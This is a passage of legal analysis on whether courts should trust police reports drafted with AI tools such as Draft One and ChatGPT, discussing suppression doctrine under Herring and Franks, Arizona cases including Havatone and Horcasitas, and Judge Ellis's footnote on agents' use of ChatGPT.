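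Arizona courts use the same standard. In *State v. Weakland* (2019), the Arizona Supreme Court distinguished systemic negligence from "simple, isolated negligence," which does not lead to suppression. Two years earlier, in a DUI case, it had found a routine practice of DPS, the agency that arrested Quidera, serious enough to rule out a good-faith defense under Arizona law. The Arizona Supreme Court's *State v. Don Jacob Havatone* (2017) concerned a driver whom an air ambulance had taken to Nevada after a crash. Arizona officers had his blood drawn there without a warrant while he was unconscious. DPS did this routinely, without considering whether each case was a real emergency, according to Midpage's *State v. Don Jacob Havatone*. (Prosecutors kept the evidence in the end. In *State v. Havatone* (2019), an appeals court applied the good-faith exception because a Nevada law at the time allowed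 the blood draw.)

A defense lawyer could try to describe AI drafting in the same way. If a department knows that its software invents symptoms of drunkenness and keeps using it without effective checks, the next invented symptom is a predictable result of the department's choices. Records Mother Jones obtained give this argument some support, because they show police departments almost uniformly turning off Draft One's optional safeguards, such as planted errors and a minimum amount of editing.

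The strongest reply is that this argument assumes a constitutional violation. *Herring* is about what courts should do after police have violated the Constitution. Under *Franks*, a negligent falsehood does not invalidate a warrant, so there may be no violation to remedy, however often the software repeats the mistake. The *Herring* majority also noted that for 25 years the Court had never suppressed evidence over police conduct no more blameworthy than the bookkeeping error in that case. In *Havatone*, the DPS practice was itself the constitutional problem every time officers followed it. By contrast, a department that tells officers to check every draft can say that its policy is lawful and that one officer failed to follow it.

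This reply is convincing for a department whose software makes occasional, unpredictable mistakes. It is weaker if supervisors knew about a specific fault and did nothing, because that begins to look like recklessness, which *Franks* does cover. The remaining difficulty would be that the officer who signed the affidavit did not know about the fault. In a footnote, the *Franks* majority said that police can't protect one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through a colleague who doesn't know it is false. A court could apply that principle to a reckless police chief, but doing so would extend it considerably.

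The defense would also have to prove that the fault recurs, which would require first drafts and recordings from many cases. Most departments neither save the drafts nor audit the reports. This argument is therefore harder to make against a department that never looks for a pattern of errors than against one that finds a pattern. A judge could reduce that advantage by treating the failure to audit as part of the negligence.

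### How other courts have responded

Apart from Fenzel's two orders, there appears to be no reported ruling as of 2026 on whether a court should accept a report written with Draft One or Truleo, and no appeals court decision on either product. Trial judges may have dealt with the issue in unpublished rulings. Guilty pleas and missing disclosures also keep many AI-drafted reports from reaching a judge who might question them.

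The best-known comment from another judge is a two-sentence footnote about ChatGPT in a long November 2025 opinion by U.S. District Judge Sara Ellis. Protesters and journalists in Chicago had sued federal immigration authorities that fall over their use of tear gas and other force. The footnote describes a body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Lauer, 2025, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*).

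Ian Adams, who ran the Manchester trial of Draft One, called the agent's method "a nightmare scenario." Courts judge an officer's use of force largely from that officer's perspective. A model given one sentence and some pictures has no access to what the agent perceived or thought.

The footnote is weak precedent. Ellis wrote only that ChatGPT "may" explain the inaccuracies, and she was deciding a civil lawsuit about crowd control, not whether to admit a report in a criminal case. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated her order restricting the agents on 5 March 2026 in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, after the plaintiffs had moved to drop the case. The appeals judges considered the order far too broad. They questioned Ellis's finding that the government's witnesses were categorically not credible, and they warned future courts not to adopt her findings without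 further analysis. They did not discuss ChatGPT, so their decision neither endorses nor rejects what she wrote about it.

### The Horcasitas ruling and the Arizona court committee

Arizona's appeals court has ruled on AI-generated material used at a sentencing. Its September ruling in the Horcasitas case concerned only an AI video of the victim, Christopher Pelkey, and threw out the sentence but left the manslaughter conviction in place. The sentencing judge had said he "loved" the video and had imposed 10.5 years, although prosecutors had asked for nine, according to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*.

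Judges can consider a wider range of information at a sentencing than at a trial, but the appeals court held that the information must still meet a minimum standard of reliability. Defense lawyers could make a similar argument about initial appearances, where the rules of evidence are also loose. The court objected only to the AI-generated parts of the video, not to the real footage of Pelkey. A lawyer might therefore argue that a judge should trust a body-camera recording but not the narrative that software generates from it.

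The comparison fails because the two cases differ in who can vouch for the words. Pelkey was dead, and his sister had composed what the AI version of him said. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the appeals judges described those words as coming from her "imaginings." A trooper who files an arrest report saw the events, signs the narrative and can answer questions about it. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reported on 30 October that prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, so the appeals ruling may not be final.

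The Arizona Supreme Court has asked its AI committee for standards that cover only judges' own use of AI. According to ABC15, the court aims to preserve public trust that AI "has not replaced human decision-making." The standards might cover whether Fenzel could use AI to summarize a probable cause statement, but not what he should do when a trooper has used AI to write one. The court could ask the committee to consider police reports as well.
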